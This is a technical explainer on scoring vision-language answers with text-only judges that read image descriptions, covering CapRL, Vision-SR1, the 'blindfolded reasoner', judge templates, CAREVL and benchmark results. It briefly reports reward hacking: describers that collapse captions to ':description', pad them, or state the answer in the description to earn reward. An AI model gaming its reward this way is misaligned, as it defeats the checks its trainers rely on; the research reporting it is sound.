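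### What a missing fact costs the judge

A description can lose 10% of the facts about an image and cost the judge much more or much less than 10% of its accuracy, depending on which facts the judge needs. Let c be the share of preference pairs for which the description contains the deciding fact. Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability j on those pairs and with probability g on the others. Its accuracy is then

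accuracy = cj + (1 − c)g

The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the formula and do not come from any study. Suppose the description contains the deciding fact for 70% of pairs, and the judge is right on 90% of those and guesses on the rest:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

A judge without the deciding fact can do worse than guessing. It tends to prefer the worse answer when that answer reads better, as the wrong answer about the mugs did. With g = 0.3, the accuracy falls to 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72.

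If the builder needs 0.85, with j = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the description has to contain the deciding fact for 87.5% of the pairs, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.85. If c stays at 0.7, the builder needs a judge that is always right when the description contains the fact, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. No judge can score higher at that c while it guesses on the remaining pairs.

False descriptions do more damage than gaps. Take the first example again, but suppose that for 10 of the 30 points outside c the description gives the deciding fact wrongly. The judge trusts it and reaches the right verdict only one time in ten:

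0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.74

With these numbers, deleting a false statement helps the judge as much as adding a missing fact. The deletion raises the judge's chance of judging the affected pair correctly from 0.1 to 0.5, and the addition raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. A describer that leaves out what it can't make out, such as the shape of a half-hidden yellow object, is therefore more useful to a judge than one that guesses.

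A score on CaptionQA is not an estimate of c. CaptionQA weights all its questions equally, but the fact that decides a preference pair is often one that an answering model got wrong, such as a count or a position. Describers are the same kind of model and have similar weaknesses, so for many sets of pairs, c is probably lower than the describer's score on general questions.

A builder can directly estimate how much the descriptions leave out. For each preference pair in a sample, people who can see the images write a question whose answer is the fact that decides the pair. A text-only model then answers these questions from the descriptions, with the option to reply "cannot answer". The share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, estimates c. The share of "cannot answer" replies estimates how often the deciding fact is missing, and wrong answers mostly come from false descriptions.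 Running the judge on the pairs in each group gives j, g and the judge's accuracy under false descriptions. With 200 pairs and c near 0.7, the margin of error on c is about six points either way.

### Rewarding a describer for useful descriptions

A test that a program can mark automatically can also serve as a reward. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a describer on this principle. The describer writes several captions of the same image. A small text-only model reads each caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, with the options in a random order each time. The caption's reward is the share it gets right:

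R(caption) = (number of correct answers) / N

where N is the number of questions sampled. If the text-only model answers three of four correctly, the reward is 0.75. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each caption with the others in its group and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

A large vision-language model wrote the questions. Xing and colleagues kept a question only if a smaller such model answered it correctly with the image and wrongly without it, which left about 75,000 images. They then compared describers on eleven benchmarks by having one fixed text-only model answer from their captions. Captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model they started from, gave an average accuracy of 39.9%. Captions from the trained model gave 48.3%, the same as those from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The text-only model was small, so a stronger one might have shown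 more of a difference between the trained model and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

One question per image was enough for most of the gain. Rewards from judges that looked at the image and rated the caption directly worked badly. One judge favoured short captions, and during training the captions shrank until the describer wrote nothing but ":description". Its average ended at 38.4%, lower than before training. Another judge favoured long captions, and the describer learned to pad them with material unrelated to the image. A reward based on answering questions is harder to exploit in this way, but it covers only what the questions ask about. A caption can therefore mention a teapot that isn't in the image without lowering the reward, if no question concerns it.

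*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images by first describing the visual information it needs, then reasoning, then answering. In a second pass, the same model answers again from the question and its own description, without the image. The description earns a reward of 1 if this second answer is correct and 0 if not, plus a small bonus for the right format. The first answer has its own reward, and the training keeps the two signals separate until the end. Because the model checks itself, no other model has to run alongside it.

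On seven benchmarks, the method did better than training on the same data with a reward for the answer alone. The average rose from 50.7% to 52.2% for a 7B model in the Qwen family and from 46.0% to 49.5% for Mimo-VL-7B. The Qwen model's gain was modest compared with the 9.2 points it had already gained from training on the answer alone. Mimo-VL-7B gained more from the description reward than from training on the answer alone, which had added only 1.6 points. The Qwen model improved much more on one spatial benchmark, OmniSpatial, from 31.1% to 44.2%.

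Li and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the right answer even though its description of the image is not enough to reach it, which suggests that it relied on general knowledge. For the 7B Qwen model, the rate was 10.1% without the description reward and 9.8% with it. It fell on three benchmarks, rose on three and stayed the same on one. This is weak evidence that the reward makes the model rely more on the image. Li and colleagues also warn that some gains in mathematics may come from better use of language.

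In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call their version of the test the "blindfolded reasoner". Their model alternates between passages describing what it sees and passages of reasoning. A separate 14-billion-parameter text-only model receives only the question and the descriptive passages. The perception reward is 1 if that model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the reward for the final answer plus 0.3 times the perception reward.

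When the model answers wrongly, training uses the perception reward to adjust the penalty on the passages describing what the model sees. If a reasoner without the image could answer correctly from those passages, the model probably saw correctly and reasoned badly, so training reduces the penalty by a fifth. If it could not, training raises the penalty by a fifth.

The 7B model averaged 60.5% on nine benchmarks, up from 51.9% before this training. Without the perception reward, accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks such as MathVista hardly changed, as expected if the reward improves perception rather than reasoning.

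Wang and colleagues also checked the blindfolded reasoner against people. Three annotators judged whether each of 979 sets of passages contained enough to reach the correct answer, and the reasoner agreed with the majority on 86.3%. Most of its errors were wrong rejections. People found 90 of the 385 sets it rejected sufficient, and 44 of the 594 it accepted insufficient. The test is therefore likely to overstate somewhat how much a describer loses, at least with a text-only model of that size.

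A description can also earn the perception reward by containing the answer (answer shortcutting). In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question asks which of four company logos is missing from some slides. The passage that should only record what is in the images ends by stating that AWS is the correct answer, so the blindfolded reasoner only has to copy it. The perception reward then measures the same thing as the answer reward and no longer shows whether the description would have been enough without the stated answer. CapRL's caption reward is less open to this, provided that the describer does not see the questions.

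### Patterns that resist description

All these rewards depend on the description containing the facts needed to answer a question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some visual patterns, such as mazes, are hard to put into text, but argue that the description does not have to reproduce the picture. A model that reasons step by step has to extract separate facts from the image anyway, for example that a line slopes upwards, and the test only checks whether the description contains the facts needed for the particular question.

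The reply works well for charts, documents and most diagrams, but less well for the maze. A maze on a grid of 20 by 20 cells has 760 places where a wall could separate two cells, and Wang and colleagues penalise descriptions longer than about 800 tokens. A complete description would use nearly all of that limit even at one token per place. The only short description that would be enough is the route, which is the answer itself.

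The same objection applies to Vision-SR1's reward. The model's gain on OmniSpatial is some evidence that descriptions can carry more spatial information than models usually put into them, but the model also had the image during that benchmark, so the result does not show that the description alone was enough.

In CapRL, a question about something no caption can express does little harm. Apart from lucky guesses, every caption in the group fails it, so it doesn't favor one caption over another and the describer learns nothing from it. Such a question does more harm with the blindfolded reasoner. If the model answers it wrongly, the raised penalty falls on its description, although no description could have passed.

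The reply covers fewer cases for a judge than for a model solving problems. Two answers may differ over whether a portrait looks like its sitter, or whether a repaired photo still looks natural. People can often decide this at a glance without being able to list the facts they relied on, so a describer has nothing definite to write down.

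## Scoring an answer from the description

Besides the description, the builder has to choose what to give the judge and what the judge should return. Published pipelines use four kinds of judge: a text reward model that returns one number, a language model that explains its verdict and gives a score from 1 to 5, a judge that picks the better of two answers, and a judge that only compares an answer with a reference answer. The templates below are for a judge that cannot see the image.

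### A text reward model

A text reward model expects a user's message and an assistant's reply, and it scores the reply. The description therefore goes into the user's message, together with the question:

```
Description of an image: {description}

Question about the image: {question}
```

The answer goes where the reply normally would, and the model returns a score such as 1.4. Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question is meaningful, because the pairwise loss trains only that difference.

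This form needs the least computation, since the model reads the text once and writes nothing. It also scores each answer separately, which is how *JudgeBench* (2024) distinguishes reward models from pairwise judges. Eight answers need eight runs, and their order cannot affect the scores. But a reward model doesn't follow instructions. If the builder adds "this description may be incomplete", the sentence just becomes part of the message that the answer replies to.

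Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this form as a baseline in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*. A vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, described each image after being given the question, and a text reward model scored the answers with that description added. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 hard preference pairs about images, the descriptions raised the accuracy of one reward model, Tulu-2.5-RM, from 38.9% to 43.8%, and that of another, Tulu-3-RM, from 43.0% to 46.7%. Both models still did worse than guessing, which would give 50%.

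In one of the paper's examples, the reward model Tulu-3-RM scored two answers about a photo of bananas without any description of the photo. It gave 1.40 to the better answer, which counted at least 26 bananas, and 2.34 to one that counted 47. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a 72% chance that people prefer the answer with the wrong count.

### A judge that explains and gives a score

A language-model judge can follow instructions, so the template can explain what the description is:

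```
An assistant that could see an image answered a question about it.
You cannot see the image. You have a description, which may leave
things out.
```

Description: {description}
Question: {question}
Answer: {answer}

For each claim in the answer, state whether the description supports
it, contradicts it or does not mention it. Then give a score:
5 = supported on everything the question asks, and complete
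4 = supported on the main point, with a small gap
3 = the description does not settle whether the answer is right
2 = contradicted on a lesser point
1 = contradicted on the main point
```

The prompt in *ViLBench* (2025), written for judges that see the image, also defines the score levels in words. Without definitions, a judge has to decide for itself what separates a 4 from a 5. Li, Lin and colleagues had their image-reading judge rate accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance from 1 to 5 each and then give an overall score. A judge that averaged the four ratings would give a 4 to a wrong answer rated 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, so the template above ties the score to the facts.

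The main advantage of this form is that a person can read the explanation and find the claim that lowered the score. It can also score a single answer without comparing it to another. But the judge has to write a paragraph for every answer, and a five-point scale produces many ties.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict but justify it by the wrong criterion. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had judges compare answers based on a supplied text, then had GPT-4o check whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. When only the verdicts that passed this check counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average across six models.

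### A judge that picks the better answer

```
Description of the image, possibly incomplete: {description}
Question: {question}
Answer 1: {answer 1}
Answer 2: {answer 2}

Which answer is more accurate about the image? Compare the claims on
which they differ with the description. Reply 1, 2, or "cannot tell".
```

VL-RewardBench includes a prompt of this kind for judges that see the image. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) reuses it almost unchanged to compare captions on criteria that include accuracy and relevance. A text-only version needs the description in place of the image and should preferably include the third option.

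Comparing two answers suits a text-only judge because the judge can concentrate on the claims that differ. It also directly produces the preference pairs that DPO needs. According to Xu and colleagues, verdicts on pairs match people's judgments better than separate scores do. But judging every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while a reward model needs only eight runs.

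Judging each pair in both orders is worthwhile for all but the strongest judges. Xu and colleagues counted a judge as right only if it picked the better answer in both orders, so guessing gets 25%. The best of their 20 models, OpenAI's o1, got 55.3%. That average understates how well such a judge would do here, because it includes pairs where one answer was better only because it was shorter. On those pairs, o1 got 15.3% for questions and 27.0% for summaries. When one answer to a question contained claims that the text didn't support, o1 got 84.4%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably better.

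### A judge that checks against a reference answer

```
Question: {question}
Correct answer: {reference answer}
Answer to check: {answer}

Reply 1 if the answer to check agrees with the correct answer, allowing
for paraphrase and converted units. Otherwise reply 0.
```

Comparing an answer with a reference answer is the simplest task for the judge, and it needs no caption. *VisionThink* gives the judge separate rules for two kinds of reference answer. If the correct answer is definite, such as a length, the judge compares strictly but accepts converted units. If it is open-ended, the judge accepts any answer that reflects the reference without adding factual errors. The score is 0 or 1 because, according to the paper, a graded score would leave more room for misjudgment.

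The judge can only partly apply the rule for open-ended answers because, like *VisProve*'s judge, it can't check details that an answer adds to the reference. This is still the form to use for short answers to questions with one right answer, whenever a reference answer exists.

### What is unfamiliar to a text reward model

Developers train text reward models on conversations between a user and an assistant, where a long block of text is usually something the user pasted in for the assistant to summarise, correct or discuss. It rarely stands for an image that the assistant can see and the reward model cannot. The training data therefore gives the model few examples of an answer scoring lower because its number differs from the one in the block. The model may even penalise an answer for beginning "In the photo". No published study seems to have measured how often reward models miss such mismatches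 or penalise such phrasing.

The nearest evidence comes from retrieval, where a model answers from documents that a search has found. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models and judges on 1,485 preference pairs, with the documents in the prompt. Four of these models also vote in CAREVL, the pipeline described at the end of this section. They chose the better answer on 69.2% to 76.6% of all pairs, 74% to 81% of pairs with general questions, and 57% to 68% of pairs that depended on whether each sentence cited the right source. Checking citations is closer to checking an answer against a description, so the 57% to 68% range is probably the better guide.

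*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on a sample of Xu and colleagues' pairs. Skywork-Reward-8B, a text reward model, chose the better reply in 46.3% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When the better reply correctly said that the text did not contain the answer, the model chose it only 2% of the time. A Skywork reward model of the same size got about 70% on the pairs that test abstaining in RAG-RewardBench, so the result depends heavily on how the pairs are constructed.

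Franzone and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Ministral-8B, on 2,540 pairs that included a supporting text. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7%. The largest gain was in recognising when a refusal was right, from 30% to 78%. On pairs where one answer made unsupported claims, accuracy rose from 74% to 80% for questions and stayed at 56.8% for summaries. Training on pairs with descriptions may therefore help a text reward model, but recognising unsupported claims, the skill that matters most here, improved least.

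In retrieval, the answering model and the judge have the same documents, so a claim that isn't in them is unsupported. But when a judge scores an answer about an image from a description, the answering model has seen more than the judge. The description may leave out the wallpaper, for example, and a reward model trained on retrieval pairs would learn to penalise a true remark about it.

### Where the description goes and what to call it

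The position of the description in the input varies. The language-model judge in CAREVL receives the question, then the caption, then the two answers. The published algorithm for CAREVL's text reward models lists the caption and the answers but no question. The question should be included, because without it a reward model can't score whether "four mugs at 4.50" answers it.

Putting the description before the question can let the judge process a general caption once for all questions about the image, because many systems that run language models can reuse the computation for text that prompts share at the start. No published test seems to compare positions for the description while keeping everything else the same.

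In *VCap* (2026), the judge sees the image, which the prompt treats as ground truth, and a reference caption, which the prompt labels "auxiliary context". A text-only judge has to use the description in place of the image, but the label should still make clear that it is only a description. Labeling a caption "Image:" would encourage the judge to treat it as complete. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how rubrics, reference answers and other material in the prompt bias judges, which is a reason to be cautious about any label that makes the description sound authoritative.

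Researchers have tested two related choices, though not with images. Xu and colleagues found that judges did slightly better when the prompt named only the criterion that decided the pair than when it set out a whole hierarchy of criteria, with most of the gain on pairs about conciseness and justified refusals. They also found that most judges did worse as the supplied text grew longer, over a range from a few tokens to more than 11,000. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that completely irrelevant information made little difference to most judges of whether a request or reply was safe. Most captions are short compared with Xu and colleagues' texts, so a few unnecessary sentences are probably harmless.

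### Details the description does not mention

A judge can treat a detail that the description doesn't mention as false or as unknown. Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025), in *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, effectively chose the first. Three GPT models rated 762 image descriptions by comparing them with descriptions that people had written. They gave each one an accuracy A, a completeness C and a hallucination penalty P, all between 0 and 1, and the penalty covers details "not mentioned in human descriptions". The overall score is

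S = 0.6A + 0.4C − P

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. Suppose an answer is accurate and complete and adds two true details that the human annotator skipped, for which the judge sets P at 0.2. It scores 0.8. A thinner answer that covers three quarters of the reference and adds nothing scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The rule therefore favours answers that mention only what the annotator mentioned, as TouchStone's hallucination test did.

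In another part of the evaluation, Abdoli and colleagues do separate omissions from errors. An answer gets 0 for leaving out a detail in the reference and −0.5 for getting it wrong. A text-only judge also needs to separate claims in the answer that the description contradicts from claims that the description doesn't mention.

How a judge should treat details that the description doesn't mention depends on the type of description. If an object list omits an object, that counts against an answer that mentions it only if the annotators looked for that kind of object. An omission from a caption usually means very little, and the prompt should say so. But a judge that never penalises unmentioned details also accepts invented ones, such as a teapot that isn't in the image. The builder can have the judge list unmentioned claims separately, then check them against the image by other means.

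No published study seems to have run the same judge with and without an instruction on what to do when the description omits something. Judges in Xu and colleagues' tests were poor at preferring a justified refusal to a confident answer. For example, o1 chose correctly on 48.4% of pairs where refusing was justified, compared with 96.0% where the text contained the answer and refusing was wrong. But the text-only model in *CaptionQA* usually chose "cannot answer" when it was given an empty caption and that option. An explicit "cannot answer" option is therefore likely to work better than a general warning that the description is incomplete.

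### The mugs under two templates

The description in the earlier example is "a shelf with several red mugs and a price tag". Answer A correctly gives four mugs at 4.50, and answer B gives five at 5.40 in smoother prose.

A text reward model reads the description and the question as the user's message, and each answer as the reply. Suppose it gives A 1.1 and B 1.9, a gap similar to the one in the banana example. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that B is the better answer, but the output doesn't show that the description lacked the information needed to choose between them.

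With the pairwise template, a careful judge reaches a different result. The answers differ on the count and the price. "Several" fits both four and five, and the description doesn't give the price, so the judge should reply "cannot tell". The builder can then drop the pair or send it to an image-reading judge. With the invented numbers from the previous section, a judge that replied "cannot tell" whenever the deciding fact was missing would be right on 90% of the pairs it did judge, compared with 78% for one that guessed.

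If the description becomes "four red mugs on a shelf, with a price tag of 4.50", the pairwise judge can choose A because B contradicts the description on two points. The reward model's scores should also shift towards A, but the shift has to exceed the 0.8-point lead that B's prose earned. The small gains that Li, Lin and colleagues measured suggest that the shift is often too small.

### CAREVL: text reward models as a filter

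A pipeline can also use text reward models to decide which training labels to trust. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, do this to train a judge that reads the image itself:

1. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o, answer about 75,000 questions about images.
2. GPT-4o looks at the image and two of the answers, picks the better one and explains why.
3. Another vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, writes a caption of the image.
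4. Five text reward models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each vote for one of the two answers on the basis of the caption.
5. If at least four of them agree with each other and with GPT-4o, the pair counts as high-confidence.
6. The new judge trains on 60,000 high-confidence pairs by supervised fine-tuning, which means learning to reproduce GPT-4o's verdict and explanation.
7. The other 15,000 pairs go to DPO.

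For each of those 15,000 pairs, Dai and colleagues sample ten verdicts from the fine-tuned judge. They keep GPT-4o's choice as the correct label if the reward models voted three to two, and use the reward models' choice if four or five of them opposed GPT-4o. A text-only judge, Llama-3.3-70B, then reads the caption and scores each verdict from 0 to 100 for relevance, accuracy, logic and clarity. They use DPO to train the new judge to prefer the highest-scoring correct verdict to all the others, including correct ones with lower scores. Dai and colleagues call this Best-to-Worse sampling.

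Under these rules, the captions do more than filter pairs, because whenever at least four reward models agree, their choice becomes the label. GPT-4o, which was given the image, only determines whether the pair goes to supervised training or DPO. If Qwen2-VL-72B captioned the mugs as vaguely as in the example and four reward models preferred B for its prose, the pair would train the judge to prefer B, whichever answer GPT-4o chose.

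For the high-confidence pairs alone, the filter works well if the reward models make independent mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o is right on 80% of pairs, and each of the five reward models is also right 80% of the time when the caption contains the deciding fact. For those pairs, at least four of the five reward models are right 74% of the time, and at least four are wrong less than 1% of the time. The filter keeps 59% of these pairs, and nearly all their labels are correct. If the caption lacks the fact and the reward models guess at random, the filter keeps 19% of pairs, and 80% of their labels are correct, no better than GPT-4o alone. So the filter mostly selects pairs that can be decided from the caption. But the reward models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because all five read the same caption and three come from the same Skywork series.

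Xu and colleagues found that a majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, because the judges hardly agreed. CAREVL's supervised stage avoids part of that problem by setting aside the pairs the voters disagree on.

Dai and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing the parts one after another, so each row of the table also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The judge here is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, and the figures are percentages correct on VL-RewardBench.

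| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAREVL | 74.2 | 66.3 | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| Without Best-to-Worse sampling | 54.2 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 54.9 |
| Also without DPO | 56.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Also without the text reward models | 48.7 | 46.5 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

Dropping the text reward models lowered overall accuracy from 54.3% to 49.8%. The models thus added a useful 4.5 points without access to the images, though Best-to-Worse sampling, which also relies on a text-only judge reading captions, added more. Dai and colleagues report no run in which the reward models voted without captions, so some of the 4.5 points may come from the models' general ability to recognize a good answer.

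Reasoning accuracy stayed flat, at 55.0% with the text reward models and 55.3% without them. Dai and colleagues suggest that a short caption limits the reasoning that the reward models can check, so few reasoning pairs pass the filter and the judge learns little from them. This is plausible, but they don't report how many reasoning pairs passed. The best version of CAREVL, built on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, was also weak on reasoning. It beat GPT-4o overall, 70.7% to 65.8%, but scored 60.8% on reasoning, against GPT-4o's 70.5%.

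The captioner in CAREVL's algorithm receives only the image. A direct test of the explanation would be to give the captioner the question too, as Tu and colleagues did with theirs, and count how many more reasoning pairs pass the filter.

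## Checking the scores against people and against judges that see the image

As with CAREVL, the agreement figures for TouchStone and VisIT-Bench don't show how much the description helped. They measure how often a judge with a description agreed with people, but not how often it would have agreed with no description or with the image.

### Three runs on the same answers

A builder can find out by having the judge score one set of answers three times: with no information about the image, with the description, and with the image itself. People who can see the image label the same answers. Each run then has an accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge matched the people. If A₀ is the accuracy with no image information, A_d with the description and A_i with the image, then

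share of the image's value that the description recovers = (A_d − A₀) / (A_i − A₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge's accuracy is 62% from the wording of the answers alone, 74% with the description and 82% with the image. The image adds 20 points and the description adds 12, or 60% of that gain. A builder who measured only the 74% would not know that the judge reaches 62% without the description.

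If A₀ is close to A_i, the ratio is useless because the image hardly matters, as with the MMMU questions. If A_d is lower than A₀, the description is misleading or distracting the judge.

It is best to use the same image-reading model for all three runs and withhold the image in two of them, so that only the input changes. A text reward model can't do the run with the image, so another model has to do it, and the gap between the scores with the description and with the image then includes a difference in judging skill.

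All three runs should also use the same answers, because the differences between runs are often small. Suppose the judge's verdicts with and without the description differ on 80 of 500 pairs, and the verdict with the description is right on 50 of those. The judge is then right on 20 more pairs with the description, a gain of 4 points with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If each run used a separate set of 500 pairs, the margin would be over 5 points and the result would be inconclusive.

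### MLLM-as-a-Judge: no image, a description, the image

Chen and colleagues ran all three conditions. Six vision-language models answered questions about images from 14 datasets, which include photos, charts, web pages and maths problems. Six of the researchers labelled the answers. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, picked the better of two answers or called a tie, and ranked several answers from best to worst.

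The runs without the image used a sample of 612 single answers, 425 pairs and 110 rankings. In these runs, GPT-4V received either nothing about the image or a detailed description it had written earlier. The run with the image used the whole collection of 5,883 single answers, 8,256 pairs and 1,470 rankings. Chen and colleagues added four of the 14 datasets late in the project, so the table also gives GPT-4V's results on the first ten.

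| GPT-4V's task | No image information | Description | Image, 14 datasets | Image, first 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores: correlation with people's scores | 0.299 | 0.435 | 0.490 | 0.557 |
| Pairs, counting ties: accuracy | 49.1% | 54.4% | 63.6% | 68.3% |
| Pairs, leaving out ties: accuracy | 86.8% | 87.8% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| Rankings: distance from people's order (lower is better) | 0.394 | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.325 |

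The description helped most with single scores, where it raised the correlation between GPT-4V's scores and people's from 0.299 to 0.435 (1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 that they were unrelated). With about 600 answers per run, that rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The description gave 71% of the improvement that the image gave if the comparison is with all 14 datasets, and 53% if it is with the first ten.

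On pairs with ties, the description helped only about a third as much as the image did. The 5.3-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples, so it may be due to chance. The description did not help with rankings.

On pairs without ties, GPT-4V did ten points better with a description than with the image. The description can't be the reason, because GPT-4V did almost as well with no information about the image. The gap probably comes from differences between the samples. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that language models can judge answers about images if they have good descriptions. GPT-4V also returned a verdict on all 425 pairs when it had the description, but on only 355 when it had no image information. Chen and colleagues skipped a pair if GPT-4V refused or broke the required format on both of two tries.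 If the 70 missing pairs were those that most needed the image, the 86.8% score without image information is too high.

The weaker judges Llama-2-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5, which accept only text, all gave single scores that were less like people's when they had the description. GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.223 to 0.154, and Mixtral's accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 73.1% to 54.3%. A long description may have been more distracting than informative for these models. Models of that generation are obsolete, but a team that uses a small judge to save money should still check that the description helps.

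Chen and colleagues also tested a form of describing first, in which GPT-4V worked through the image and the instruction in three extra steps before judging, with the image still in view. It hallucinated less but also agreed less with people. On the first ten datasets, its accuracy on pairs with ties fell from 68.3% to 56.3%, and the correlation for single scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299. Chen and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the earlier steps carried over into the verdict. Mistakes by a separate describer can carry over in the same way, and a text-only judge has no image to correct them with.

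### A description in front of a text reward model

The model-merging paper by Li and colleagues has the clearest test of descriptions with a text reward model. Its baseline, called the cascade, is the pipeline from the previous section, with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as the describer. The paper mainly proposes a way to make a text reward model accept images without training it. The reward model and the vision-language model were both built from Llama-3.1-8B, so their internal weights correspond one to one. Li and colleagues merged these weights, then kept the vision-language model's image encoder and the reward model's scoring layer. The merged model takes an image and an answer and returns a score.

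The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench, in percent, with Tulu-2.5-RM as the text reward model.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM, no image information | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM with a description (the cascade) | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision with the image | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
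| Best merged model, image withheld | 44.8 | 38.3 | 58.8 | 44.5 |
| Best merged model with the image | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 |

The image added 15.2 points for the merged model, and the description added 4.9 points for the text reward model. The gap is widest on the hallucination pairs, where the image added 23.4 points and the description 6.4. Both added little on reasoning pairs, because those pairs depend more on whether the answer's argument is coherent.

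The describer partly explains this result. When Llama-3.2-11B-Vision judged the pairs from the image, it did slightly worse overall than the cascade that used its descriptions. A model that can't interpret an image well enough to pick the better answer probably can't describe the fact that decides between the answers either. The test is therefore good evidence against pairing a small describer with a small text reward model, but weak evidence about pairing a strong describer with a strong language-model judge.

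### How a judge falls below chance

Four of the five judges in the table did worse than chance. This can happen when a benchmark's builders choose hard pairs. Suppose a judge always picks the better-written answer, and that answer is also the more accurate one in 800 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, so the judge is right 80% of the time. If a benchmark keeps all 200 pairs in which the less accurate answer is better written, and only 100 of the others, the same judge is right on 100 of 300 pairs, or 33%.

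Li and colleagues show pairs on which the text reward models made this kind of mistake. For a question about what is still on a tray, the better answer mentions two portions of fries, and the worse one mentions two hot dogs and some fries. Without any information about the image, Tulu-2.5-RM gave the better answer 0.57 and the worse one 1.21. In another pair, both answers describe a propeller plane on the tarmac, and the worse one adds details such as a pilot and co-pilot in conversation, fuel trucks and an information sign. Tulu-3-RM gave it 4.74, against 3.95 for the better one. These models have learned to reward detail, which usually does make an answer better, but they can't check it against the image. Chen and colleagues measured a related bias in judges that see the image. When they lengthened answers without changing the meaning, GPT-4V's scores rose by 0.6 points on average and Gemini's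 by 0.75.

A judge that scores below 50% on VL-RewardBench is following misleading cues when a fluent answer is false, but it won't necessarily do worse than chance on a builder's own data. These cues matter most in training, because a policy that learns to earn high scores will produce increasingly fluent answers.

The image-reading models that Li and colleagues list for comparison were released in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55.3% and GPT-4o mini 41.5%. Today's leading models are several generations newer, so these scores can be used to compare the cascade with other models of its time, but not to choose a judge now.

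### Choosing the best of eight answers

Li and colleagues also used the judges to pick answers. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision wrote eight answers to each question, and the one the judge scored highest counted as the final answer. On one test, the vision set of MMMU-Pro, a collection of difficult college-level questions, the cascade did better than every merged model. Random picks were correct 18.4% of the time, picks by Tulu-2.5-RM without a description 21.4%, picks by the best merged model 22.7% and picks by the cascade 23.4%. With Tulu-3-RM, the cascade reached 23.7% and the best merged model 21.8%.

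The likely reason is that the questions in the vision set are printed inside the picture. Without a description, the text reward model doesn't receive the question, and a description that transcribes it gives the model the text it was trained to work with. On MMMU-Pro's standard set, where the question comes as text, the cascade scored 30.9%, against 29.2% for random picks and 31.6% for the best merged model. These differences are all small, but they suggest that describing the image first suits material that is mostly text.

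The results on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photos, do not fit as neatly. The cascade with Tulu-2.5-RM got 43.2%, below the 48.2% for random picks, and the best merged model got 64.2%. With Tulu-3-RM, accuracy was 27.4% without a description and 38.3% with one. The prompt asked for a single word or phrase, so the reward models may have favoured longer answers that broke this instruction. The describer may also have misread the writing. A builder could separate these causes by scoring the same answers again with the correct transcription in place of the description.

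### When a person has already written the answer

Text-only judges do much better when a person has written a reference answer. Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test that uses the text-only GPT-4 as judge. The test has 96 questions about images, covering 12 object topics and eight types of mistake, such as wrong counts and wrong positions. For each question, GPT-4 received the names of the kinds of objects in the image, a human answer and the model's answer, and labeled whether the model's answer contained a hallucination. Its labels matched people's in 94% of cases on answers from LLaVA-13B and from IDEFICS-80B, another open vision-language model.

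One of the paper's examples shows why the human answer helps so much. The question is about the gender of the person riding the motorcycle, and the human answer is that no one is riding it. A judge given this answer can mark both "a woman" and "a man" as wrong. A general caption that mentions a motorcycle by the road might not give the judge enough information to do that.

The 94% agreement should be discounted somewhat, because Sun and colleagues chose the questions so that LLaVA-13B would hallucinate on them. A judge that reported a hallucination every time would therefore agree with people on most of LLaVA-13B's answers without reading them. The paper doesn't report how often such a judge would agree with people, and Sun and colleagues checked agreement on only one pair of models. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, since these answers make few claims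 that a judge could contradict.

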